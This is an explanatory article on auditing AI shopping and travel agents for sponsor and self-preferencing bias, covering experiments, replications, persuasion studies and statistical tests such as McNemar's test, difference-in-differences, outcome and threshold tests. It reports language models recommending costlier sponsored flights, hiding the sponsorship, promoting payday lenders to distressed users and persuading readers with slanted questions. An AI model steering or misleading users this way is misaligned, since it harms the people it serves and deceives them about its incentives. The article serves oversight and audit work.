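| System prompt | Chooses X | Chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| No sponsor | 60 | 40 |
| X is sponsored | 70 | 30 |
| Y is sponsored | 40 | 60 |

Sponsorship adds 10 points to X's share and 20 to Y's. An auditor who sponsored only X would report an effect half as large as the one on Y.

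Switching sponsors also deals with a weakness of the on/off comparison. A sentence about commissions may suggest to the model that it works for a shop, and the model might then favour expensive products, whoever makes them. The two sponsored versions differ only in the sponsor's name, so only the name can explain why X's share is 30 points higher when X is the sponsor.

The auditor should draw the sponsor at random for each run, as with the favoured products in a mock shop, so that quality can't explain the result. A random draw also stops the auditor from picking the sponsors most likely to produce a scandal. In some runs the sponsor will have the better product, and a shift towards the sponsor will help the user. The auditor should report those runs separately from the ones where the operator's incentive conflicts with the user's interest.

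### Two flights to Mumbai

In the flight test described earlier, Wu and colleagues chose three airlines at random and named them as sponsors in the system prompt. The user asked for help getting to Mumbai. The model saw a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and another on a comparable schedule for $500 to $700, so the sponsored flight would cost the user at least $500 more.

The researchers tested 23 models, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and user profile, which suggested either a privileged or a disadvantaged background. A rate based on 100 trials has a margin of error of up to about 10 points. Averaged over all conditions, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time. Most models recommended it less often to disadvantaged users, and the number recommending it more than half the time fell from 18 to eight. For these users, the rate was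 80% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen-3 Next, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

Letting the models reason first widened the gap in sponsored rates between rich and poor users. The rate rose by an average of 17.5 points (±10.4) for privileged users and fell by 9.0 points (±10.5) for disadvantaged users. The average fall could be due to chance, although several individual models improved significantly. More reasoning helped agents resist the shop's pressure in CAVEAT, but an auditor can't assume that it also makes them more loyal.

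Wu and colleagues also tested users who could afford only the cheaper flight, and the models recommended the sponsored one 21.4% of the time on average. When the user couldn't afford either flight, the rate was 31.5%. Lower rates for poorer users don't by themselves show concern for those users. An agent built only to maximize the company's income would also recommend the sponsored flight less often to people who can't pay for it, because they generate no commission.

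The sponsored flight in the main test was always the expensive one. Drawing the airlines at random rules out a preference for a particular airline, but a model might well favor expensive flights when its user seems rich, even without a sponsor. An auditor repeating the test should add runs with no sponsor and runs in which the cheaper flight is sponsored. Without these runs, the auditor can't tell how much of the difference between rich and poor users is due to sponsorship.

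In another test, the user asked to book a flight they had already chosen, with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1, with reasoning, brought up the sponsored alternative in about 94% of runs. Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably about 95% of the time. Because of the random draw, an honest assistant should find that flight better no more than half the time, and less often given its price.

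None of the models misstated facts such as the price or the number of stops, but they did leave facts out. When they mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and concealed the price 21% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably, but it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time when it mentioned that flight. If the user went ahead with the original booking, a purchase record would not show these omissions, even though they bear directly on whether the user consented.

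### Rerun the test and ask for a table

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with rates from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The OpenAI models averaged 53.0%. GPT-4o's rate was 45%, well below what the original results implied, most likely because OpenAI had changed the model behind the name.

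Like many such studies, the replication used AI models as judges to classify the replies, and two errors in this setup nearly led to wrong conclusions. At first the researchers gave the judges too little room for their output, and some used all of it on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. This produced a sponsored rate of 4.7%. The judges could also read each model's private reasoning, and when they found the word "sponsoring" there, they concluded that the model had told the user about the sponsorship. This produced a concealment rate of 3%, against about 96% in the original study. Either error could have led an auditor to clear an operator wrongly. An auditor should therefore publish the code and the raw replies, and read a sample of replies before trusting the judges.

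Maier and colleagues also tested four requests that users could add to their prompts to protect themselves. The most effective was about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) long and asked for a neutral comparison table first. It cut the sponsored rate from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53.0% to zero for the OpenAI models.

Asking for a table is an easy defence for anyone buying a flight, at least through these models. But test requests that happened to ask for a table would have made all twelve look nearly impartial, so the auditor should use the wording that ordinary shoppers use. Counting how often the agent recommends the cheaper flight would also help, since an agent that supplies a table and no recommendation would score zero too.

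A table does little to help a user who doesn't need the product at all. In another of the repeated experiments, the models had instructions to promote three payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. Both OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 100 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The count covered any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so it could include warnings against payday lending. A check of 30 replies suggested that such warnings inflated the count by less than 2%.

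### Tell the agent whom it serves

An auditor can keep the sponsor fixed and change the agent's role. *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) does this by varying whom a shopping agent acts for, according to Li. Wadi and Ma call the result "role-induced sponsorship bias" in their subtitle. If an agent favours sponsors when prompted to act as the shop's assistant but not as the customer's, the operator could remove the bias by rewriting a sentence of the prompt, and would have little excuse for not doing so.

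Wu and colleagues ran a similar test with the flights, telling models to act only for the customer, only for the booking company, or for both equally. Most models recommended the sponsored flight least often when working for the customer and most often when working for the company, though many fell well short of putting the customer first. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more under almost any of the three instructions, often in over 90% of trials, even when told to serve only the customer. So even if an operator showed an auditor a system prompt telling the agent to serve the user, the auditor would still need to test how the agent behaves with that prompt.

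Small changes in wording mattered much less. Two paraphrases of the original prompt produced no significant change in the sponsored rate.

### Measure what persuasion costs people

When the agent only recommends, the user can refuse, so Salvi and colleagues tested people. They ran two experiments in January and February 2026 with 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The chatbots ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with no significant differences between the models.

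The earlier comparison between the persuasive chatbot and search changes two things at once, the interface and the instruction to persuade. The full set of conditions separates them:

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% |
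| Same, told to hide its intent | 40.7% |

Moving from search to a neutral chatbot added 4.4 points, which could be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points. An auditor of the operator wants this second figure, because only the instruction changed. The labels and the warning made no significant difference.

The chatbots seem to have done much of their persuading by making the alternatives less appealing. They added caveats about unsponsored books or gave them short, flat descriptions, and conversations with more of this were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so some other feature of those conversations may explain the link. Only 22.3% of the people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias, so a lack of user complaints is weak evidence that an agent is impartial.

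But the experiment did not show that these people were worse off. After choosing, each participant could keep the book or take $1 instead. If persuasion had pushed many of them from books they valued at more than a dollar to books they valued at less, more of them should have taken the money. The share who kept their book was between 30.3% and 38.7% in every condition, with no significant difference between any two (p = 0.104 for the overall comparison). People who had used a chatbot were also more satisfied with the experience than those who had searched, though no more confident that the book suited them.

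The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by a non-significant 1.2 points with search. Most people who had kept a book they were persuaded to choose still kept it after the disclosure. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced people and not just made them comply.

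This is the best evidence here about harm to actual people. It is evidence against a large loss but can't exclude a modest one. With about 400 people in each condition, a gap of less than about 7 points between two conditions could not be distinguished from chance. The $1 offer also detects a loss only when the book's value to the user falls below $1. Someone steered from a book worth $3 to them to one worth $1.50 would keep the book either way, so the $1.50 loss would not appear in the data. Sponsorship was also random, which limited the harm because the sponsored books were on average as good as the rest. An operator promoting its most overpriced products would probably do more harm, unless users found those products harder to like.

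### Count the pairs that changed

Different people used each version of the bookshop. Simulated shoppers allow a sharper comparison, because the auditor can put the same shopper through both versions. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) does this for travel agents. A language model, told that its company earns commission, writes a message recommending a package of flights and a hotel. Each simulated traveller considers the package first with this message and then with a plain factual description, which gives the auditor a pair of decisions to compare.

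Most pairs are uninformative, since the traveller accepts both times or refuses both times. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that changed. Let b be the number of travellers who accept only with the commission message, and c the number who accept only with the plain description. If the message makes no difference, each changed pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With n = b + c, and m the smaller of b and c, the exact two-sided p-value is:

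p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

If b and c are equal, p is 1. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. In one run of 270 pairs, eight travellers changed towards the commissioned package and none changed away from it. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all eight going towards the package would be 1/256. Doubling this to include the chance of all eight going away from it gives p = 2/256, or about 0.008.

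The other 262 pairs don't change the p-value, but they do count towards the effect size, which is 8/270, or about 3 percentage points. An auditor should always report both. Pairing makes such a small effect detectable. If the auditor had compared two separate groups of 270 travellers, with acceptance rates of 50% and 53%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have run from about −5 to +11 points.

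Liu's main runs had 143 pairs each. When a Qwen model played the travellers, the commission message raised acceptance by 7.7 points (p = 0.003), which corresponds to 12 travellers switching to the commissioned package and one switching away. With a Llama model, acceptance rose by 3.5 points, a net change of five travellers. Even if only five travellers had switched, all towards the package, p would be 2/32, or 0.06. An auditor needs at least six changed pairs to get p below 0.05, however many pairs they run.

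The 270 pairs came from a supplementary run with the Llama travellers, added because the main run was too small. Adding data after a disappointing result is risky, because an auditor who keeps collecting pairs until p falls below 0.05 will raise false alarms more than one time in twenty. Auditors should therefore fix the number of pairs in advance. The test also assumes that pairs are independent, which isn't quite true of travellers in the same market. Liu's further tests across a range of settings allow for this.

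None of the travellers is a person. A language model reads the message and rates how well the package seems to fit, how trustworthy and risky it seems, and how urgent the decision is. A fixed formula turns those ratings into an acceptance or a refusal:

accept if value − price + effect of the message ≥ the traveller's threshold

Liu caps the effect of the message at 5% of the traveller's budget in the main setting, so the size of the steering depends partly on a number he chose. He also used travellers close to their thresholds, where a small push can change their decision. The 7.7 points therefore can't be applied to a travel site's customers as a whole.

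The comparison also changes the style of the message along with the incentive. The control is a bare factual template, while the commission message is enthusiastic sales prose, which might win over some travellers even if nobody earned a commission. A closer control would have the same model write a recommendation under the same prompt with the commission removed. McNemar's test would still apply, and a positive result would be better evidence about the operator.

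### Steer the question and leave the ranking alone

In all these trials, the model that was told about the sponsor also made or worded the recommendation. Li, who devised the example of the two users with identical headphone records, separated the two roles. The model that recommends was not told who the sponsor was, but a second model, which asks the user one question about their preferences, was. Li gave this second model one of three instructions: to ask about a useful trade-off, to stay helpful given that the platform gains from one product, or to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's.

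The recommender chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases after a neutral question, 16 after the mild commercial instruction and 28 after the slanted question. The slanted question left 12 simulated users worse off and none better off. Li tested each set of products and preferences twice, swapping the sponsorship, so the 40 cases cover only 20 separate situations and McNemar's test would overstate the evidence.

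The mild instruction didn't change any of the choices, and the model still asked about both important attributes in 39 of the 40 cases. This is reassuring about that instruction and that model, GPT-6 Sol, but even if the 40 cases were unrelated, seeing no changes would be consistent with a true rate as high as 7%. The result also doesn't contradict the flight test, where the models were older and a similarly soft cue was given directly to the model making the recommendation.

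An auditor who saved a conversation and tested only the final recommendation, with and without the sponsor, would have missed the slanted question, so the switch has to cover everything the operator controls, from the questions to the final ranking. Reading the conversation may not help much either. An AI judge reviewed 20 of the conversations with slanted questions and rated every recommendation consistent with what the user had said, although five of them lowered the user's utility by more than 0.05. When asked separately, the judge did identify that the questions had left out an important trade-off.

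Qiu and Mei cite Perplexity's "Sponsored Follow-Up Questions", which the company has reportedly phased out, as one of the few known examples of a company selling influence over questions. They point out that detecting this kind of influence requires estimating whether the user would have made the same purchase without the suggestion. That estimate is fairly easy if the auditor can replay the whole conversation with simulated users whose preferences are fixed in advance, but with real users it requires a control group.

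### When an outsider cannot flip the switch

Most of these trials test a model with the auditor's own system prompt, not a finished product with its operator's instructions and contracts. If the operator won't cooperate, the auditor can look for times when the incentive changed for reasons unrelated to the audit. Economists call such a change a natural experiment and have studied Amazon in a similar way.

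Suppose a kettle maker stops paying commission to an agent's operator in March. The auditor has been sending the same requests to that agent, and to a rival that never earned the commission, since January:

| | Chose the maker's kettle before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that lost the commission | 40% | 28% | −12 points |
| Rival agent | 22% | 20% | −2 points |

The rival's 2-point fall estimates what would have happened anyway, perhaps because the kettle became more expensive. Subtracting it leaves a 10-point fall that the auditor can attribute to the commission. This method is called difference-in-differences. With 400 requests in each of the four groups, the 95% interval for that fall is about 1 to 19 points.

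The estimate is only right if both agents would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The auditor should distrust it if their choices were already drifting apart in January and February. A model update in March could also produce the whole 10 points. A single change is therefore weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger if several makers start and stop paying on different dates, especially if the agent's choices shift when payments start and shift back when they stop.

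Advertising has spread country by country, which suits this method. Google put ads in its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and extended them to 11 more countries by December, according to Maier and colleagues. An auditor who asked the same product questions before and after ads arrived in those countries, and over the same period in countries without ads, could have checked whether the recommendations moved towards advertisers. OpenAI's expansion of ChatGPT ads to 26 countries offered a similar chance to test its promise that ads don't influence answers.

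An auditor who has no records from before the ads began can still compare accounts with and without ads on the same day. ChatGPT shows ads on its Free and Go tiers but not on Pro, so the auditor could send identical requests from both kinds of account. The tiers may run different models, and the auditor would have to rule that out as the cause of any difference in the results.

Bonus schemes avoid that problem because the incentive can change overnight while the agent stays the same. In the CFPB's example, a payment depends on the comparison site reaching 1,000 applications. If further applications earn it nothing extra, the site has hardly any reason to favour the provider after the 1,000th. A drop in recommendations just after that point would be difficult to attribute to the product. However, the auditor needs to know when the site reached the target, which usually means getting the contract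 or the payment records from one of the two companies.

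## Test purchase records for favouritism

An auditor can look for favouritism in records of real purchases, even if the operator's commissions don't change during the audit or the same company owns the agent, the shop and some of the products. The auditor can check whether the agent chose the operator's products more often than similar ones, or whether those products turned out worse for the people who received them. Economists have tried both tests on Amazon's own brands, but either test can wrongly suggest that an honest company is favouring its own products.

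### Compare similar products

The like-for-like test uses regression, a calculation that estimates how an outcome varies with one feature while the others stay the same. For a shop's search results, a simple version is:

rank = a × own brand + b × price + c × rating + … + search effect

"Own brand" is 1 for the shop's products and 0 for all others. The search effect is a separate constant for each search, so the regression compares a kettle only with other products in the same results. Rank 1 is the top of the page, so if *a* is −4, the shop's own products appear four places higher than others with the same price, rating and so on.

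A shopping agent usually buys one product instead of ranking them all, so the auditor can add the own-brand indicator to a conditional logit, the choice model that Allouah and colleagues used in their mock shop. A coefficient of 0.4 would multiply the odds that the agent buys an own-brand product by about 1.5, raising a 10% chance to 14%. The auditor needs data on every option the agent could have chosen, including any missing from its logs.

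The auditor must also decide whether to control for each product's position in the shop's results. Doing so separates the agent's favouritism from the shop's. But if one company runs both the agent and the shop, it may favour its own products by ranking them higher, and controlling for position would hide that favouritism. It is safest to report the result with and without the control.

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, ran the test on real searches. In 2022, 184 frequent Amazon shoppers in the US installed a browser extension that recorded 3,019 of their searches, with 228,281 results. In searches where at least one Amazon brand appeared, Amazon's products had an average position of 33, compared with 43 for other products. Amazon's products were also cheaper, at about $26 against $38, and had more than twice as many customer ratings, so they may have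 deserved some of their higher placement.

Within the same search, Amazon's brands appeared 6.2 places higher than other products. When the researchers also controlled for price, ratings, delivery speed, relevance to the search and other visible features, the advantage fell to 3.8 places, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 to 5.8. Sponsored products appeared 6.6 places higher than similar unsponsored products.

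### Quality that the records leave out

The 3.8 places could still have an innocent explanation. Farronato and colleagues did not have click or purchase rates, which Amazon has and could reasonably use to rank products. Suppose two kettles have the same price and rating, but the lid of one tends to break after a month. A shop that knows this from its returns data will rank the sturdier kettle higher. If that kettle is the shop's own, its higher position will look like favouritism in the regression.

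The researchers checked one such explanation, that shoppers prefer brands they recognise. Products from 86 well-known brands, such as Duracell and Pampers, appeared less than one place higher than similar products from other brands, and the difference could be due to chance. So brand recognition alone probably doesn't explain Amazon's advantage.

In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) went further and estimated the hidden appeal. They gave participants shopping tasks on Amazon, recorded every product each person saw, and fitted a model of what people chose. If shoppers choose a product more often than its price, rating and delivery would predict, the model treats the excess as appeal that the records leave out. In this newer data, Amazon's brands again appeared about four places higher than similar products. Controlling for hidden appeal reduced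 the gap to about two places. This smaller gap is better evidence of favouritism, but it depends on the model being right about how people choose.

Missing information can also hide favouritism. If a house brand is worse than it looks, a shop could lift it from the bottom of the page to the middle, and the regression would show nothing unusual. Controls can cause the same problem. A product that the shop promoted last year will have collected more reviews, so an auditor who controls for the number of reviews may attribute this year's favouritism to those reviews.

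### Look for a sudden change

Quality that an auditor can't observe rarely changes overnight, so an auditor can learn more from a sudden shift in an operator's rankings than from the rankings at any one time. Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny*, entered the same 100 search terms every week on 22 national Amazon sites from June 2023 to March 2024, collecting over 8 million listings. For each week, he estimated how much higher Amazon's own-brand products appeared than other products with the same price, ratings, sponsorship and eligibility for Prime, Amazon's membership scheme.

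The advantage was about 30 places until October 2023, when it fell to about 20. Other common brands, including Logitech, Samsung and Ziploc, kept roughly the same positions relative to similar products. A general change to Amazon's ranking would probably have moved some of them too. These brands serve as a control, as the rival agent does in a difference-in-differences comparison.

About a quarter of the ten-place shift came from Amazon ranking the same products lower. The rest came from a change in which of its products reached the first three pages of results, the only pages Waldfogel collected. Amazon was reportedly closing some of its house brands at the time, which could have produced a similar pattern. But among products still on sale, the chance that an Amazon product appeared in those pages fell by about 8 percentage points.

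Waldfogel attributes the shift to a change in favouritism, assuming that the unmeasured appeal of Amazon's products did not change abruptly. That seems reasonable over a few weeks, but it doesn't establish whether 30 places or 20 was fair. Amazon stated in March 2024 that its rankings were neutral. If they were, Amazon had been favouring its own brands the previous summer. But the old positions may have been deserved, in which case the new ones are too low.

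Waldfogel's estimate of 30 places is not comparable with the four that Farronato and colleagues found, because Waldfogel used different searches and controlled for fewer features. The large gap between the estimates is a good reason to distrust the level from any one regression. The four-place estimate may also be out of date. Farronato and colleagues recruited their participants between June and early October 2023, so nearly all the shopping tasks came before Amazon changed its rankings.

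The change came a month after the EU designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" under its Digital Markets Act, which bans such companies from ranking their own products above similar ones from other sellers. The US Federal Trade Commission had also just sued Amazon, partly over its search results. Amazon's advantage fell by a similar amount in the EU, the US and elsewhere, so the company was not just complying with the EU law where it applied. If scrutiny prompted the change, auditors have another reason to ask for records from before an investigation becomes public.

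### Compare the same products in two countries

Amazon product pages sometimes include a box recommending one similar item. For *What's In the Box?*, Dendorfer and Seibel (2025) collected the pages of 14,610 products from both the US and Canadian sites in early 2025. Of these products, 632 belonged to Amazon's own labels, almost all to its largest, Amazon Basics.

| | Canada | US |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon products recommended in a box | 82.4% | 76.6% |
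| Rival products recommended in a box | 0% | 5.6% |
| Amazon product pages with a box | 0% | 29.3% |
| Rival product pages with a box | 32.6% | 54.2% |

In Canada, the box never recommended any of the 13,978 rival products, and it never appeared on an Amazon product's page, where it might have sent the shopper elsewhere. Hidden quality is a poor explanation, because the products are the same in both countries. It would also be strange if Canadians liked Amazon Basics so much more than Americans do that they never preferred a single rival. Amazon's products lose a larger share of their sales than rivals do between the US and Canada, which suggests they are less popular there.

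Dendorfer and Seibel also estimated how much this reduced rivals' sales. In the US, rival products that appeared in a box sold about 25% more than other rivals with similar features. In Canada, the same products did not appear in a box and sold about 3% less than the others. Losing the box was therefore associated with a fall in sales of about 22% (0.97 / 1.25 ≈ 0.78).

The 22% figure is right only if these products would otherwise have had the same advantage in both countries. This assumption is less certain than the difference in treatment. Amazon's US site may recommend products that are selling unusually well in the US, perhaps because of a local advertising campaign, and those products would then have a smaller advantage in Canada even if the boxes were identical in both countries. The researchers, however, consider their figure conservative, because all rivals in Canada face the same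 promotion of Amazon's products, so the ones used for comparison may have lost sales too. The sales figures are also rough, because Amazon publishes only rounded minimums such as "700+ bought in the past month", and not for every product.

An auditor could compare a shopping agent's purchases across countries in the same way if its operator owned a brand or earned commissions in only one of them. Because the comparison finds only differences between countries, it would miss an agent that favoured its operator equally in all of them.

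### See how the choices turn out

The economist Gary Becker proposed a test in 1957 that uses the outcomes of decisions, so the auditor doesn't need to know everything the decision-maker knew. Suppose a bank lends to both Black and white applicants, and the Black borrowers repay more often. The bank may have demanded more of Black applicants, lending only to exceptionally reliable ones. The auditor can compare repayment rates without seeing the applicants' credit histories.

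Favouritism towards a product should leave the opposite trace. If a shop lifts its own kettle to third place when it deserved tenth, the kettle should sell less than other kettles do in third place. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, turned this idea into a test of rankings. They suppose that a platform gives each product a score and lists the products in order:

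score = κ₁ × ln(price) + κ₂ × appeal + ψ × own brand

A product's appeal is how much shoppers like it, net of its price and regardless of its position in the list. A platform that sets κ₁ to zero ranks purely for shoppers, and one that sets κ₁ equal to κ₂ ranks for sellers' total revenue. Rankings between the two trade one group's interests against the other's. A ranking is biased if ψ is not zero, because the platform could then drop the special treatment and make either shoppers or sellers as a whole better off without hurting the other group.

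Two products at the same rank have about the same score. If they also have the same price and one belongs to the platform, a positive ψ means the platform's product reached that rank with less appeal. The auditor therefore compares sales of products at the same rank and price. Lower sales for the platform's products are evidence of favouritism.

This definition is too lenient for a shopping agent. A platform that took 4% of every sale could rank products to maximise revenue, place the $90 grinder above the $60 one, and still count as unbiased. Its interests would match those of sellers as a group, but the user would be worse off. An agent that is supposed to serve its user should have κ₁ equal to zero, so the auditor should also check whether expensive products satisfy users less than cheaper ones at the same rank.

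### Two tests that disagree

Reimers and Waldfogel compared the tests on simulated shops whose true bias they knew. Each shop ranked 50 products using two features, only one of which the researcher could see. They varied the bias and how strongly the hidden feature was associated with the platform's own products.

The outcome test gave the right answer 98% of the time and the like-for-like test 78%. When there was no bias, the like-for-like test was right only 13% of the time, because differences in quality that the researcher couldn't see looked like favouritism or its opposite. In one comparison, the platform's products had an average rank of 14 both in a strongly biased shop and in an unbiased shop where they had hidden advantages in quality. The outcome test never got the direction of the bias wrong, and its only errors were failures to detect small biases.

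The results on real platforms were less tidy:

| Products that the platform might favour | Like-for-like test | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own books in its daily Kindle deals | Rank number about 24% lower, so favoured | Sold 50% less at the same rank, so favoured |
| Chain hotels on Expedia | 0.6 places lower on the page, so disfavoured | 0.8 points more likely to get a booking at the same rank, so disfavoured |
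| Major-label songs on Spotify's new-music lists | 1.2 places higher, so favoured | About 47% more streams at the same rank, so disfavoured |

For Amazon, the tests show favouritism in the same direction but of different sizes. The estimate is about 5 places in a list of 50 from the like-for-like test, about 43 from the outcome test, and 24 from a fuller model. The sales data are also uncertain. A third party infers them from sales rankings, and they may not distinguish borrowing from buying, which matters because nearly all of Amazon's own books are available through its Kindle Unlimited subscription.

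Expedia doesn't own hotels and has no obvious reason to disfavour chains, so the small effect there may be a mistake in its ranking. Reimers and Waldfogel chose Spotify because the major labels own stakes in it. The contradiction may arise because major-label songs are more popular than their recorded features suggest. Spotify may then rank them higher than songs with similar features, but not as high as their popularity warrants. The extra streams may also come from the labels' own marketing, in which case streams measure marketing as well as how much people enjoy the song.

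This problem is worse when auditing an agent. The test assumes that a given rank helps all products equally, which is false if the agent describes its operator's products more warmly than the rest. Sales would then reflect the agent's persuasion and make favoured products look better than they are. Salvi and colleagues showed how much a chatbot's wording can change what people choose. Instead of sales, the auditor should use something that happens after the purchase, such as a return.

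### When an equal standard looks unequal

An agent that buys products instead of ranking them poses a further problem. Products at the same rank have about the same score, but those an agent bought may have scored very differently, since the auditor knows only that each was good enough to buy.

Suppose an agent buys any product with at least a 70% chance of satisfying the user. The operator's own products all have a 75% chance. Half of the rival products also have a 75% chance, and the other half have a 95% chance. The agent applies the same standard to every product and buys all of them at one time or another. Its users are satisfied with 75% of the operator's products and 85% of the rivals', so the outcome test would wrongly indicate favouritism.

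Economists call this infra-marginality. A lower standard would show in the marginal products, those that only just passed, but the average also includes products that passed easily. The rival products have a higher average here because some are excellent, not because the agent demanded more of them.

The same problem can hide favouritism. Suppose the agent requires rivals' products to have a 70% chance of satisfying the user, but its operator's products only 60%. If all the rivals' products have a 75% chance, while half the operator's have 65% and half have 95%, users will be satisfied with 75% of the purchases from rivals and 80% of those from the operator. The agent will appear to favour rivals, because their products satisfy users less often, even though its threshold for them is higher.

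A test for favouritism can mislead even when the auditor examines only the products that barely passed. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) shows that if the decision-maker considered something the auditor doesn't see, this can invalidate the test, even if that factor is unrelated to the groups being compared.

For example, suppose an agent accepts a 60% chance of satisfaction when the user is in a hurry and requires 80% otherwise, whoever makes the product. Hurried users are equally common for all products. But 90% of the operator's borderline products have about a 60% chance of satisfying the user and 10% have about an 80% chance, while the proportions are reversed for rivals' products. The operator's borderline purchases will then satisfy about 62% of users and the rivals' about 78%, even though the agent applies the same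 rules to both. Canay and colleagues find that the test is valid if the standard varies only with the decision-maker and the group, and not with anything else that the auditor can't observe. Here, the auditor could solve the problem by comparing hurried users only with other hurried users.

### Estimate the standard

In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) developed the threshold test, which estimates the standard directly. They used it on 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina to see whether officers needed less suspicion to search some drivers than others.

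The test assumes that officers estimate each driver's chance of carrying contraband and search everyone above a threshold, which may depend on race. Within each group of drivers, those chances follow a bell-like or skewed curve with its own average and spread (a beta distribution). The share of drivers searched is the area under the curve above the threshold. The share of searches that find contraband is the average chance among drivers above the threshold. The test fits the curves and thresholds that best reproduce both shares.

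Each group in each department has three unknowns (the average, the spread and the threshold), but the records provide only two numbers, so many combinations would fit equally well. Simoiu and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the average and spread each combine one effect for race and another for the department, so that a difference between groups carries over from one department to the next.

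In Raleigh, officers searched 4% of Black drivers, finding contraband in 16% of those searches, and 2% of white drivers, finding it in 13%. The threshold test indicates that officers held Black drivers to the harsher standard, searching them when the chance of finding contraband was above 6%, compared with 9% for white drivers. The success rates alone would suggest the opposite. The estimated curves suggest that the success rate was higher for Black drivers because a larger share of them were obvious cases, perhaps with contraband in plain view.

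For a shopping agent, product types such as kettles and headphones could take the place of police departments. The auditor would need at least three groups of products, for example the operator's own, those it earns commission on and the rest. With only two groups, the unknowns would outnumber the recorded shares however many product types the auditor added, whereas three groups and five product types give 29 unknowns and 30 shares. Even then, the auditor must assume that the operator's products differ from the others in much the same way across all types. That would be wrong if, say, its cables were excellent and its clothes poor. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, criticise the threshold test for being sensitive in this way to the exact form of the model.

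### Require two signs of favouritism

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler test, which requires knowing only how often the decision-maker chose each group and how often those choices succeeded. Applied to an agent, it finds favouritism only if the agent chose the operator's products more often *and* those products satisfied users less often.

Neither sign is reliable alone, but together they are much stronger, and the auditor doesn't need to know whether the operator's products are generally better or worse than the others. If they are worse, the agent would choose them less often under an equal or stricter standard, so if it chooses them more often, the standard must be lower. If they are better, the ones chosen under an equal or stricter standard would satisfy users at least as often as the others, so if they do worse, the standard must again be lower.

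In the earlier example, the agent bought all the products, so the operator's products had no advantage in selection. The test correctly gives no finding of favouritism, even though satisfaction was 75% against 85%.

The argument requires that one group be generally better than the other, meaning that the operator's share of products steadily rises or steadily falls as the chance of success rises. Gaebler and Goel found this to be approximately true in data on lending, law students, bail and police searches. In simulations based on those data, the test almost never indicated discrimination against the wrong group. When they applied it to 2.8 million police stops in California, it indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 of 56 agencies, and most of the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test implausibly suggested discrimination against white people by about a third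 of the agencies.

The assumption holds less clearly in shops. A company that controls the quality of its own brand may produce kettles that are all about equally good, while thousands of outside sellers offer everything from excellent kettles to useless ones. Suppose the earlier example also includes weaker rivals, so that a third of rivals have a 50% chance of satisfying the user, a third 75% and a third 95%. The agent still requires 70% from everyone, so it accepts all of the operator's products but only two-thirds of the rivals. Satisfaction is still 75% for the operator's products and 85% for rivals. Both signs are present, so the test wrongly finds favouritism. The operator's products are all in the middle of the range, so their share first rises and then falls as quality improves.

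An auditor can check for this by comparing the shop's return rates for individual products, counting purchases made without the agent as well. If the rates vary much more among rivals' products than among the operator's, agreement between the two signs is weak evidence.

### Apply the tests to an agent

In *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, Haupt extends self-preferencing to AI agents. An agent can favour its provider when it chooses which shops to consider, which pages to open, what to summarise or what to put in the basket. Under Haupt's definition, a product's connection with the provider may affect the agent's choice only through an accurate prediction of how well the product will serve the user. An agent may therefore prefer its provider's kettle because it arrives sooner, but not because the provider earns more from it.

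If the agent records such a prediction for each product, the auditor can compare products with the same predicted satisfaction. Among kettles that the agent gave an 80% chance of satisfying the user, the operator's should satisfy the same share of users as the others. If they satisfy only 70%, the agent's predictions for them are too high. Comparing products this way, or at the same position in a ranked shortlist, avoids most of the problem of infra-marginality. But most agents probably don't record usable predictions, in which case the auditor will have to rely on what the agent considered and bought.

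Suppose the records for one type of product contain these figures:

| | Operator's products | Rival products |
|---|---|---|
| Times the agent considered one | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Purchases | 600 (30%) | 1,600 (20%) |
| Returns within 30 days | 72 (12%) | 128 (8%) |

The agent chose the operator's products 10 percentage points more often, and users returned them 4 points more often. The 95% confidence intervals are about 8 to 12 points and 1 to 7 points, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance. If quality varies about as much in both groups, these figures are good evidence that the agent applied a lower standard to the operator's products. If the agent had chosen them only 15% of the time, the test would have been inconclusive, because the operator's products might simply have been worse on average.

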